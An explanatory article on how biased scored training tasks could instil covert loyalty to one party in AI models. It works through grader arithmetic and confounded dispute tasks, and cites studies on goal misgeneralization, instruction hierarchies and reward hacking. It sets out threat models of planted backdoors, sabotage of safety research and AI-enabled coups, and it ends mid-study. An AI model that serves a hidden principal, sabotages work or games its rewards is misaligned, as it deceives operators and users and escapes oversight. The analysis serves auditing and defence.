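# Reinforcement-learning environments as a way to train covert loyalty into AI models

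## What are a secret loyalty and a reinforcement-learning environment?

Reinforcement learning is a way of training an AI model by letting it attempt tasks and scoring the results. Developers use it to turn large language models into agents, programs that carry out work with tools such as a web browser, a code editor or an office system. The model trains on many simulated jobs, such as fixing a bug, finding the cheapest flat in a given city or filing an expense report. Each job has a rule that scores the attempt, and training makes the model more likely to do whatever scored well.

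A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in a model to advance the interests of one person, company or state. Someone who biased the simulated tasks or scoring rules in a reinforcement-learning environment towards one party might produce a model that serves that party, even though nothing in the training material states that aim.

### Secret loyalty

A principal is the party on whose behalf an agent acts, a term AI researchers have borrowed from law and economics. A deployed model normally has declared principals: the developer who trained it, the operator who built a product on it, and the user who types the request. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) call a model secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests and nobody discloses this to operators, auditors or users. This undeclared principal might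 be a hostile state or an executive at the company that made the model.

Loyalty itself is ordinary. A company could write into its model spec (the document that sets out how its model should behave) that the assistant recommends the company's own products first. Customers could complain, and regulators could read the clause. Kwon and colleagues think this kind of pressure may be enough to handle open loyalties, whereas a secret loyalty is meant to escape it. They also distinguish secret loyalties from emergent misalignment, where a model picks up bad tendencies that nobody chose. A secret loyalty has a specific beneficiary, which gives an investigator something to test for.

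The definition in the paper's abstract doesn't specify whether a secret loyalty has to be intentional. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the paper from the research organisation Forethought, includes intention in the definition. This narrower definition is more useful because a biased scoring rule can be a mistake that just needs fixing, whereas someone who planted a loyalty deliberately may try again.

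"Loyalty" can sound like too human a word for all this. A commenter on Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, complained that language models lack the continuity people have, so that the concept is hard to apply to them. But the concept doesn't need an inner life. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, define the narrow kind statistically: under a certain condition, the model becomes measurably more likely than the unaltered model to produce outputs that favour the principal, and outside that condition it does not. One can check for that without settling what the model "really" wants. (Lamerton and Roger trained their own examples on written conversations that displayed the behaviour. Whether scored tasks alone could do the same is a separate matter.)

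Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the model acts on its loyalty, from a single trigger chosen in advance to any situation, which the model constantly assesses. Action-space breadth is how freely the model chooses what to do, from one fixed act to anything it judges appropriate.

An example at the narrow end of both dimensions is a coding model that inserts one particular flaw into a program whenever the request contains a certain password. This is close to what security researchers call a backdoor. At the other extreme, Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* describes a model that always pursues a hidden goal, without needing a password, and uses everything it understands about its situation to do so. The sample goal is to advance the interests of "person X"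 and to spread the same loyalty to other powerful AIs.

Banerjee imagines two mixed cases. One model behaves normally until it detects that it is doing AI safety research, then sabotages the work in whatever way it chooses. The other is loyal all the time, but only by dropping its usual refusals when a request would benefit the principal. Lamerton and Roger use a single scale instead of two axes, with the fixed-trigger backdoor at one end, the general secret loyalty at the other, and the narrow loyalties from their own work in between.

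Much of the alarm about the broad kind comes from thinking about coups. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the old observation that even dictators need soldiers and civil servants to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. If AI systems that answer to one person replace them, that check is gone. Openly demanding such systems would draw scrutiny, at least in peacetime, but a secretly loyal system would seem to serve the army or ministry that bought it until it acted for its real principal.

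Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry most about the heads of AI projects, because a secretly loyal model that helps build the next model can pass the loyalty on. The loyalty may be several model generations old by the time a military buyer runs its tests. But their argument assumes AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025, and they judged that secretly giving a prominent model such a loyalty would have been very difficult at that time.

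### How a task changes a model

Chris Barber and JS Denain, who described the business of building training tasks in a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, distinguish between environments and tasks. An environment is the simulated setting, which consists of the actions open to the model and the files, data and software that determine what those actions do. A task is one instruction in that setting, together with a grader that scores the attempt. The grader may be an ordinary program or a second language model with a written rubric. Barber and Denain admit that the boundary between environment and task is fuzzy in practice, but the components hardly vary. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), treats each task as a triplet of problem, environment and verification system.

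An invented example of an environment is an expense-report task set in a mock office with a mailbox, a shared folder and a copy of the firm's accounting software. A sales manager is back from a trade fair and wants her costs filed before the month closes. The mailbox holds eleven receipts, including a minibar bill that company policy does not cover and a taxi receipt that doesn't show the currency. Another language model plays the manager as a simulated user. It answers questions, but it reveals that she paid for the taxi in Swiss francs only if the model being trained asks.

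The task is done correctly if the accounting software contains a report whose total is right to the cent and that leaves out the minibar bill. A short program can check this by reading the software's database. If the designer also wants the manager to receive a courteous explanation about the minibar, a model has to score the message against a rubric.

During training, the model attempts the task many times from the same starting state. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. In some it never asks about the taxi, in others it claims the minibar, and in a few it gets everything right. The grader scores each attempt 1 or 0. A complete attempt, with all its actions and its final score, is called a rollout. The training algorithm then compares the rollouts.

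The comparison in its simplest form, as in the widely used method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), is a single line of arithmetic. For attempt *i* with score *rᵢ*, in a group whose scores have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the advantage is

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − *m*) / *s*

Suppose the model makes sixteen attempts at the expense report and four succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. This makes the words and actions in the successful attempts a little more probable in that situation, and those in the failed attempts a little less, before training moves on to the next task.

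Developers calculate the advantage in different ways. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's training subtracts the group's mean, but its description doesn't mention dividing by the standard deviation. Without that division, the advantages in the expense report example would be +0.75 and −0.25. The division matters most when success is rare. If only one attempt in sixteen had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +3.9 with the division and +0.94 without it. Dividing doesn't change the advantage's sign, which is positive for attempts above the group's average and negative for those below it.

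In *Avalon-M1*, an account of training a model that works as a team of agents, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) point out that popular methods give the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt. The question about the taxi gets the same advantage as the greeting at the top of the email. Training can therefore also reinforce a habit that merely tends to accompany high scores, which is how scored tasks might train a model to favour one party.

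The other feature is that, in the recipe of Zarov and colleagues, only text the model itself produces enters the update, not prompts, tool results or messages from other agents. The model trained on the expense report would practise its own side of the exchange but not the manager's, and the grader would determine which versions of that side were strengthened. Somebody who read the scenario without the grader therefore couldn't work out what the task teaches.

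### Tasks that teach nothing

Under this formula, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts if all sixteen succeed or all sixteen fail, and this shapes the trade in training tasks. In both cases every score equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and there is no better attempt to imitate or worse one to avoid. (The standard deviation is also zero, so the fraction is strictly undefined.) Zarov and colleagues, who use groups of sixteen, drop such groups.

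Developers therefore look for tasks that the model sometimes passes. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a minimum pass rate of around 2 or 3 per cent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70 per cent of the time. A task that the model never passes may be impossible, so one founder would trust it only if a person had solved it blind.

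At the lower limit, a pass rate of 3 per cent, a group of sixteen attempts has only about a 39 per cent chance of containing at least one success, so most groups of attempts at that task do not change the model. The pass rate also depends on both the task and the model, so it can change during training. The expense report might be too hard for the model to learn from in the first week, useful in the third and too easy by the sixth. A list of tasks therefore does not show which of them shaped the model unless it includes the scores.

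### Who builds the tasks, and how many there are

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers around the turn of 2026, nine by call and nine in writing. The interviewees are anonymous and some sell environments, so their figures are insiders' recollections of going rates, not audited prices. The broad picture is still informative because so little of this market is public.

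Four kinds of organisation build environments. Some are specialised start-ups that do little else. Older data suppliers such as Mercor, Surge and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labelled examples, now build environments too. AI developers also build their own, and one founder has recently seen "substantially more in-housing", partly because developers want to keep their training priorities secret. Finally, software companies are natural partners for environments based on their own products. Barber and Denain cite OpenAI's partnership with the payments firm Stripe, among others, but do not know how much of the building the partners do.

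A single task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, though unusually complex software tasks can reportedly cost $20,000. The environment costs extra. A replica of a website costs roughly $20,000, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, and a faithful copy of a product like Slack costs around $300,000, according to one interviewee. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. An exclusive deal costs four or five times as much as a non-exclusive one, so developers who don't pay for exclusivity may be training on the same tasks as their rivals.

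The first environments covered mathematics and coding. Barber and Denain's interviewees described growth in what the industry calls enterprise workflows, which involve expense reports, spreadsheets, slides and customer records. They also mentioned rising interest in tasks where the agent and user exchange several messages, which require something to play the user. This shift matters a lot for loyalty because office tasks, unlike geometry proofs, involve many parties with a stake in the result, such as a boss, a supplier, a competitor or a regulator.

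Buyers check above all for reward hacking, where the model finds a way to get a high score without doing the work. Zarov and colleagues had trouble with nearly all the publicly available environments they used, including reward hacking and incomplete instructions. DeepSeek's engineers frequently saw agents attempt reward hacking during training, in some cases by exploiting recently published security holes.

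Writing a task by hand costs several hundred dollars, too much to produce millions that way, so developers increasingly have AI write them. In DeepSeek's pipeline for coding tasks, one agent picks a software project and designs the task and its tests. Another sets up the files and removes anything that gives away the answer. Several more attempt the task, and an inspecting agent reviews the result for factual errors, tests that don't match the instructions, and openings to cheat. If it finds faults, a repair agent fixes them and the task goes through the process again. None of these checks covers whose interests a correct solution serves. For office work, DeepSeek built imitations of business software from the interfaces that appeared in its employees' and partners' sessions, and generated tasks from the model's reported failures. It credits such improvements in data and environments with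 essentially all the gains it observed from this stage of training, and describes the training algorithm as ordinary.

Published counts give a rough idea of how many environments developers use. An automated system produced 1,827 environments to train *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) for general agent work. The developers of *GLM-5* (2026), another Chinese model, built more than 10,000 from real software problems in nine programming languages. Zarov and colleagues used only 147 environments, but these contained 2,201,439 tasks. The counts are not directly comparable because environments vary in how many tasks they hold. A coding environment often contains exactly one task, as Barber and Denain explain, while a copy of a spreadsheet program may support hundreds.

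The environment suite is all the environments and tasks available in a training run. The task distribution is how often training draws on each kind of task. The two can differ widely, so a kind of task that makes up a tenth of the suite might supply half of the training, or almost none of it. Zarov and colleagues trained on 30,509 of their 2.2 million tasks, about 1.4 per cent. Their software chose environments more often when the model's average score in them was changing quickly. When it reused tasks, it prioritised those on which the model's recent attempts had differed most in score.

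## How could scored tasks teach a model to favour one party?

In October 2025 Dave Banerjee listed ways someone might plant a secret loyalty, from altered training text to corrupted human feedback. He included subverting reinforcement-learning environments, but wrote that he wasn't sure how that would work concretely. Later work hasn't explained it either. In his essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, he declines to speculate about the exact training procedure. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, treat poisoned training data as the main danger, and their examples from the later stages of training are datasets of demonstrations and human feedback, not environments. Forethought's list of attack pathways to study doesn't name environments either.

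No published experiment appears to show the mechanism from end to end, so we have to infer it from the arithmetic of training and from experiments on related kinds of training. Training can strengthen any habit that accompanies high scores. If a certain supplier tends to come out ahead in high-scoring attempts, the model can learn to side with that supplier, even if no sentence in the task suite mentions the supplier's interests.

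### Where favouritism can sit

An environment suite can favour a party through its choice of scenarios, what its simulated users want and approve of, and what its grader counts as success.

Designers may draw their scenarios from a single company's platform. *From Correctness to Preference* (2026), a paper on training agents to suit individual users, includes an assistant for merchants built from the data of 1688, a large Chinese business-to-business marketplace. That is reasonable for an assistant meant to serve 1688's merchants, but tasks set inside one platform give little occasion to ask whether a merchant would do better elsewhere. Access may also affect which companies appear in training tasks. Barber and Denain note that OpenAI has a shopping partnership with Shopify, while Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent and blocked most AI agents from its site. If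 companies differ as much in their willingness to help build training tasks, the willing ones will appear in those tasks more often.

Setting a thousand tasks in one company's software will mostly make the model better at using that software, rather than teach it to favour the company. The choice of scenarios can teach loyalty when the same party is repeatedly shown to be right in disputes that could go either way. For example, a supplier's disputed invoice might always turn out to be correct, or a ministry's critics might always turn out to have misread the figures.

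Simulated users add their own preferences to the tasks. One public benchmark in *From Correctness to Preference* has sixteen user personas, each with a structured profile, and its harder version requires the agent to infer wishes that the user hasn't stated. Each persona appears in two hundred task instances, for a total of 3,200. One line in a profile, such as a fondness for a particular airline, could therefore affect up to two hundred instances. The model doesn't train on the user's words, but they influence what it does next. If the grader counts user satisfaction, a user who thanks the agent for one recommendation and argues with another will also change the score.

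A model that gives a user airline A when they ask for it has served them well. But if nearly every user in the suite wants airline A, a model that always gives users airline A will score almost the same as one that gives users what they want.

Favouritism can enter most directly through the grader. A grading program can accept one party's product and reject an equivalent one from another. A written rubric can reward "appropriate caution" in criticism of one government and "candour" in criticism of another. If the grader is a language model, its scores may reflect preferences that nobody wrote down.

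*How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) provides some evidence of this. Parikh tracked brand recommendations through three training pipelines whose intermediate models are public. The recommendations shifted by 11 to 24 percentage points during direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. Parikh suspects the shift came from the models that judged which answers were better. In the one pipeline with a single judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, DPO moved the recommendations about 8 points towards the brands that GPT-4o itself recommends (90 per cent interval 2 to 14). This comparison is approximate because Parikh had to query a newer release of GPT-4o than the one that did the judging.

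Reinforcement learning came after DPO in these pipelines and mostly left the models' picks unchanged. In one of the three models, however, the change came at the reinforcement-learning stage when Parikh sampled answers instead of reading off probabilities. The result therefore makes a judge's taste a plausible source of bias in a grader, but it does not demonstrate this with scored tasks.

### A purchase that rewards one supplier

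Suppose a school secretary asks the model to order forty desk lamps. Suppliers A and B offer the same lamp at the same price with the same delivery date, and the task lists them in random order so that position doesn't predict the score. The grader awards 1 for buying from A and 0 for buying from B.

In eight attempts, the model orders four times from each. The mean score is 0.5. Under the formula in *Dr. MAS* (2026), a paper on training teams of agents, which divides the squared deviations by the number of attempts, the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantages are

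order from A: (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1

order from B: (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1

The supplier's name is the only consistent difference between the successes and the failures, so the update teaches the model to choose A directly.

The advantages change as the model learns to favour A. Once seven orders in eight go to A, each of those seven has an advantage of only +0.38, while the one order to B gets −2.65. Once all eight go to A, every advantage is zero and the task stops changing the model, as happens with any task the model always passes. An auditor who saw only the scores from late in the run would find a perfect pass rate and no sign of how the model reached it.

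However, anyone who reads the grader's code could detect such crude favouritism. Swapping the two suppliers' names would turn a successful attempt into a failed one, even though the secretary would receive the same lamps either way. Favouritism can be harder to detect in a task with a fair grader.

### When good work and favouritism earn the same score

A claims clerk at an online marketplace asks the model to settle a complaint. A furniture dealer says that supplier A delivered thirty-six chairs instead of forty, and wants a refund for the missing four. The dealer's warehouse signed a delivery note showing forty chairs, and the note is somewhere in the case folder. The right decision is to reject the claim, and the grader checks only the decision.

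In six of the eight attempts, the model takes the dealer's word and grants the refund. In the other two, it finds the note and rejects the claim. The share of successes is the same as in the expense report, so each success again has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure has one of about −0.58.

The grader is sound, but in each successful attempt the model both read the file properly and saved A money. The update may therefore strengthen careful reading, a habit of siding with A, or both, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. The model would also have scored 1 if it had rejected the claim without opening the folder, on the assumption that A is trustworthy.

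A task like this is confounded: doing the work well and serving a particular party always earn the same score. A little notation makes the consequence exact. Let *T* be 1 if an attempt reaches the right decision and 0 if it doesn't, and let *H* be 1 if the attempt helps A and 0 if it doesn't. Now imagine a grader that pays for a mixture of the two,

*r* = *wT* + (1 − *w*)*H*

where *w* lies between 0 and 1. At *w* = 1 the grader pays only for correct decisions, and at *w* = 0 it pays only for helping A. In the chair dispute *T* and *H* are equal in every attempt, so *r* comes out the same whatever *w* is. An honest grader and a thoroughly corrupt one would produce identical scores and identical updates. Nobody can recover *w* from the scores of confounded tasks, however many of them there are.

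If one number in the folder changes, so that the signed note shows thirty-six chairs, the clerk needs the model to grant the refund, but A would prefer that it didn't. This is a conflict task, in which serving A and serving the declared principals call for different actions. If the eight attempts split evenly between refunds and rejections, an honest grader gives each refund an advantage of +1 and each rejection −1, which trains the model away from siding with A. A grader that rewards helping A gives each refund −1 and each rejection +1.

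The grader in a conflict task rewards either good work or loyalty to A, whereas a confounded task rewards both at once. This makes conflict tasks unusually informative for an auditor. A grader that fails the correct decision in a conflict task needs an explanation, and if a suite has no conflict tasks involving A, its scores cannot distinguish good work from loyalty to A.

However, the honest grader cannot correct a model that already sides with A every time. All eight attempts at the thirty-six-chair version then fail, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model passes at least occasionally, but a developer who kept only such tasks could discard the ones that showed something had gone wrong. An auditor would want to know which tasks the developer dropped as too hard and what the model did when it failed them.

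What the model learns from confounded tasks is undetermined but not random. It will depend on the model's existing habits, how easy each rule is to follow, and the rest of the suite. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* warns that a model is not guaranteed to learn what its trainer intended, which is as much a problem for an attacker as for an honest developer. A run of disputes in which A is always right might teach the model trust in A, trust in suppliers generally, or a bias against refunds. Experiments on confounded training give some idea of which lessons models learn, but they did not involve hidden principals of this kind.

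### A bias that no single task contains

Suppose the chair dispute is one of a hundred disputes in the suite that involve A, each with different goods and documents, and that A is in the right in ninety of them. Every folder supports its verdict and every grader is correct, so a reviewer who reads the tasks one by one will correctly approve all hundred. But a model can score 90 per cent by always siding with A, without opening a folder.

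If anything is wrong here, it is the proportion, and even that may be fine. Perhaps A is a careful supplier that really does win nine disputes in ten. One can't call the proportion biased without something to compare it with, such as A's record in real disputes or the treatment of A's competitors in the same suite. (How many tasks one must sample to make that comparison is a statistical question of its own.)

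How strongly a lopsided suite rewards a lean towards A depends on how good the model is at the work. Assume that it finds the decisive document in a share *c* of its attempts, decides correctly whenever it does, and otherwise has to guess. If A is in the right in a share *q* of the disputes, a model that always guesses in A's favour has an average score of *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*. A model that guesses evenly between the parties averages *c* + (1 − *c*)/2. The gain from leaning towards A is the difference between them:

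(1 − *c*)(*q* − ½)

With *c* = 0.25 and *q* = 0.9, leaning towards A is worth 0.30, which is more than the model earns by finding the right document. With *c* = 0.95 it is worth only 0.02, and with *q* = 0.5 it is worth nothing at any level of skill. The pressure to favour A is therefore greatest when the tasks are hard for the model and the suite is lopsided, as might be the case early in training. Once the model has mastered the tasks, leaning towards A barely changes its score, so training puts little pressure on it to develop the lean or to drop one it already has.

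Song, Park and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *Source Preference in the Wild*. They used DPO to train agents on pairs of search results in which the better item was the one that met more of the user's requirements. When one website supplied the better item more often than not, the agents learned to prefer that website. Balancing the pairs weakened an existing preference. So unbalanced pairs can create favouritism even when each pair is labelled fairly. The evidence is still indirect, because the agents learned from ready-made pairs rather than from scored attempts of their own, and because preferring a shopping site is very different from being loyal to a government.

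Still, the preferences can be strong enough to give users worse results. Song and colleagues also measured them in twelve existing models that searched for products, hotels and academic papers. They looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the model selected exactly one of the two. When the worse item came from a favoured website and the better item from a disfavoured one, the model selected the worse item 68 per cent of the time at the median. The figure was 2 per cent when the websites were reversed and 19 per cent when both were neutral. The selection rate also changed when the researchers kept an item's text fixed and changed only the website it appeared to come from.

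An auditor could have caught this kind of favouritism in a suite like the hundred disputes by counting how often each party appears on the winning side, but Parikh's results suggest that counting isn't always enough. Parikh searched 260,000 of the training pairs behind one of the models for requests for brand advice. The better answer named the brand that models came to favour in only three pairs, and the worse answer named it in one. The model's picks still shifted, so the cause was probably a more general notion of quality that happened to suit some brands.

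Checking items one at a time has also failed in a related setting. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack on post-training data in which a language model screening the samples couldn't filter out the poisoned ones, even though it had a full description of the attack and of the behaviour it was meant to produce.

Small biases in different parts of a suite can also add up. The *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a document-reading model on several kinds of task in a single run. Software sends each attempt to the grader for its kind of task, and scaling the scores within each group keeps the advantages comparable across the mixture. In such a run, a slight bias towards A in claims handling and another in purchasing would affect the same weights at the same time. They would reinforce each other to the extent that the model treats A as the same party in both.

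According to the same report, the advantage reflects genuine task quality because every reward is verifiable. That seems fair for reading documents, where the designer can compare the output with a known answer. But the reward in the chair dispute was verifiable too, and there the designer could confirm that the decision was correct without knowing whether the model reached it by reading the note or by trusting A.

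### Why wouldn't the model just learn to do the task?

A sceptic will ask why training would ever teach a model the rule "serve A" instead of "do the task". "Do the task" earns full marks in every honest task, including the great majority in which A never appears, and the model already follows instructions fairly well before this stage of training begins. "Serve A" is more demanding, because the model has to recognise A and work out what would benefit A, and it earns nothing extra in a confounded task.

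Scored tasks often wouldn't teach a model to favour one party. The formula for the hundred disputes shows that the sceptic has a strong case when the model can usually do the work, or when A is in the wrong about as often as in the right. Honest conflict tasks also help, provided the model still sometimes gets them right. If most of a suite looks like that, an attacker would have to reward favouritism somewhere, and an auditor could look for those rewards.

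The reply is much less convincing when the work is hard, because a rule can be simple to state but difficult to carry out. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, "choose the item that meets more requirements" was short and fitted the labels, yet the agents also learned to go by the website. Comparing two items against a list of requirements takes careful reading, whereas the website's name is in the address. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports a study with a similar lesson, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. In that study, language models trained with reinforcement learning found and exploited loopholes to raise their reward, rather than doing the task as its designers intended.

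The rule "do the task" also doesn't determine who should supply the desk lamps. The secretary wanted forty lamps and didn't care who supplied them, so a model could do her task perfectly every time and still always order from A. The longer rule, "do the task, and prefer A where there is a choice", scores just as well with an honest grader and better with a biased one. Simplicity is a reason to expect the model to learn the shorter rule only as long as nothing rewards the extra clause. Office work is full of such choices (which supplier to shortlist, whose objection to mention first), so this seems the most serious weakness in the sceptic's case.

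Language models may already tend to serve a particular party. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) put eight leading models through 5,757 trials in which they advised a fictional company on investments that cost money now and pay off later. Without being told to, the models shifted their recommendations towards the personal interests of the chief executive they reported to. The analysis suggests that the chief executive's incentives explain the shift, rather than considerations such as how close the company was to an earnings target. Models can also learn to serve a party through deliberate training, as in *Loyal Agents* (2026), which trained agents to protect the interests of an openly assigned principal. Biased tasks might therefore only need to redirect a habit the model already has. But the chief executive in those trials was the model's declared supervisor. Deferring to whoever is in charge is different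 from serving A no matter who is in charge, and may even work against it.

Favouring a party is also different from being loyal to it. A lopsided but honestly graded suite would most likely teach a model to assume that A is usually right. A model with that default belief would grant the refund once it saw a signed note for thirty-six chairs, whereas a loyal model would look for a way to reject the claim. Honest graders never reward the loyal response over the correct one. The default would become loyalty only if some tasks rewarded helping A against the evidence, or if the model generalised by itself from "A is right" to "A should win". Banerjee and Aarne allow for something like the second route. They suggest that a poisoning technique that produces a simple bias in today's models could produce deliberate scheming in more capable ones, but they offer no experiment showing this.

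## Have models learned whom to serve from scored tasks?

The experiments closest to training a model on lopsided disputes each include some parts of that setup: two goals that earn the same score, a grader that explicitly rewards serving one side, or simulated people whose approval the model learns to win.

### The coin at the end of the level

The cleanest evidence on confounded training comes from video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained small neural networks to play a platform game called CoinRun. The character starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only thing that earns points. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same score, just as reading the delivery note and siding with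 A did in the chair dispute.

The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The trained agent still dodged the enemies competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what training rewarded. This happened even though the grader worked correctly, rewarding the agent only for getting the coin.

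An agent that runs to the right will still bump into some coins, so the failure is easy to underestimate. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper that repeats the experiment with 100,000 training levels, reports that the agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava, not because it had partly learned the right goal. An auditor who tested a model on supplier disputes would likewise need to know what score a model would get by always siding with A.

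When training rewards two lessons equally, which one an agent learns can depend on the agent as much as on the tasks. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, although nothing in its training had made colour matter more than shape. If a supplier's name and its good record always appear together in a suite, a model might similarly learn to favour either, and the suite's designer may not be able to predict which.

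A single trained system can learn two different wrong lessons. The CoinRun agent had one part that chose its moves and another that predicted how much it would score. The predictor gave its highest values to positions right in front of the end wall, but when the researchers made that wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. Someone who inspected only the predictor would have been wrong about what the agent would do.

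When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, these few counterexamples made the agent much more likely to pursue the coin, and more randomisation helped further. In the replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread across only the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere.

Two per cent may not be enough for other kinds of task. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that always lay in the top right corner of a maze. When they let the cheese appear in a gradually larger region around that corner, the agent kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

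The incentive to drop the wrong goal can be tiny. If only 2 per cent of levels separate the coin from the right-hand wall, an agent that ignores the coin loses at most 2 per cent of the available score. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes the general point that when situations that distinguish the two goals are rare, pursuing the wrong goal earns almost the same average score as pursuing the right one. The coin result shows that training can respond to such a small incentive, but not that it always will.

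A wrongly learned goal may be harder to correct in office tasks than in CoinRun for another reason. An agent that runs to the right sometimes touches a misplaced coin by accident, and training can reinforce that success. A language model that rejects every claim against A never has such a success, so honest conflict tasks can't correct it.

No one seems to have published a language-model version of the coin experiment, and language models differ enough from the game agents that the result may not carry over. The game agents learned from pixels, whereas a language model has already learned roughly what a valid refund claim is before anyone scores its first attempt. That should make the intended behavior easier to learn, but the model also starts with many other habits that a confounded score could strengthen.

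### Scored obedience to the higher-ranked party

There is much more direct evidence that scored tasks can teach a language model whose instructions to follow. OpenAI's models use an instruction hierarchy that ranks the sources of text in a conversation: the system message, then the developer who built the application, then the user, then tool outputs such as web search results. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini on tasks in which the score depends on respecting this order when instructions conflict.

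Their rule has an exact form. Start with the set *B₀* of all possible replies and go down the ranks. If *Cᵢ* is the set of replies that satisfy the instructions at rank *i*, then

*Bᵢ* = *Bᵢ₋₁* ∩ *Cᵢ* if at least one reply is in both sets, and otherwise *Bᵢ* = *Bᵢ₋₁*

A lower-ranked party gets what it asks for only when that doesn't conflict with what the higher-ranked parties want. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN, and the user asks for the PIN in one message and a weather forecast in another, the user gets only the forecast.

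Each task has a fixed higher-ranked instruction, a short grading program, and a blank for the lower-ranked message. During training, a second language model fills the blank. It drafts a message that might get the model being trained to disobey the higher-ranked instruction, then tests and revises it for as long as its budget allows. Guo and colleagues kept the underlying work easy, such as including the word "kiwi" or replying in a certain format, so that a failure usually means the model deferred to the wrong party, not that it couldn't do the work.

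The training made the model more likely to follow higher-ranked instructions, well beyond the tasks it was trained on. Across sixteen sets of tests, the average share of replies that respected the higher-ranked instruction rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. Human testers who could refine their attacks succeeded on 36.2 per cent of tasks against the original model and 11.7 per cent against the trained one. The model also deferred more in judgements that no short program could grade, as its unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6 to 0.7 per cent when the system message included a safety policy.

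The improvement was uneven, however. Compliance with the higher-ranked party rose from 0.84 to 0.95 in conflicts between system and user, and from 0.83 to 0.95 in conflicts between developer and user, but stayed at 0.86 in conflicts between system and developer. The trained model also became slightly less attractive as an assistant, as its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71 to 66 per cent. OpenAI has released the training tasks, but several of the tests are internal, so outsiders can't repeat all of them.

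One comparison in the paper is the closest language-model parallel here to the coin example. When a task involves guarding a password, a model can score as well by refusing anything that looks like a request for a secret as by working out who outranks whom and deferring to them. Guo and colleagues therefore added tasks where a request looks forbidden but is harmless, and refusing it fails. For example, a system message might include a password and a note that it isn't confidential.

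The model trained without these tasks scored 0.613 for helpfulness in safety tests, compared with 0.773 for the model trained on the full set. Its average robustness was slightly higher, at 0.957 compared with 0.941. Someone who looked only at robustness would therefore have preferred the model that had learned more of the shortcut. The parallel with the coin is imperfect, because earlier safety training had presumably already taught the model to refuse, while a preference for supplier A might have no earlier training behind it.

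A second team reached a similar design. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes rewriting a public set of checkable instructions into pairs in which the system and user instructions agree and pairs in which they conflict. It argues that the dataset must include both kinds. Guo and colleagues consider that dataset more likely than their own to produce needless refusals, and they criticise its attacks as fixed and less adversarial.

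This shows that a model can learn from scores alone to put one party before another, and can do so in unfamiliar work. But the model learns to rank parties by their position in the conversation, so whoever writes the system message outranks the user, whether the writer is a hospital or a bookmaker. A secret loyalty to a company would have to attach to the company itself, and persist even when the company had no recognised place in the conversation and gave no instructions.

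Training on the hierarchy might protect against some attempts to win a model over, since a supplier's plea in an email would arrive as tool output, which has the lowest rank. It offers no obvious protection against a preference already in the model's weights, which can take effect without any message. The contents of the tasks also matter. One of the nineteen task types in *IH-Challenge* is called "avoid-competitors", and if the same company were always the competitor, a model could learn something about that company as well as about rank.

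### Protecting a principal from the other side

Loyalty involves keeping someone's confidences as well as deferring to them. A good estate agent, for example, doesn't reveal how badly the seller needs the money. Researchers have trained models directly to do this for an openly declared principal.

In the negotiation tasks of *Loyal Agents*, the agent might be seeking a flat for a tenant whose maximum budget it knows. A second language model plays the other side. It hasn't seen the tenant's private information, so it reads the agent's reply and writes down whatever private facts it can infer. A judge compares these with a list of the facts the agent should have protected and calculates the leakage *L*, giving more weight to the more damaging facts. The judge also scores how far the reply advanced the tenant's goal, the utility *U*. Both numbers run from 0 to 1, and the reward is

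*R* = *U* − 0.5*L*

A reply scores 1 if it does the job perfectly and leaks nothing, and 0.5 if it does the job just as well but leaks everything. A reply that leaks nothing but accomplishes nothing scores 0, so the agent can't get a good score by saying nothing.

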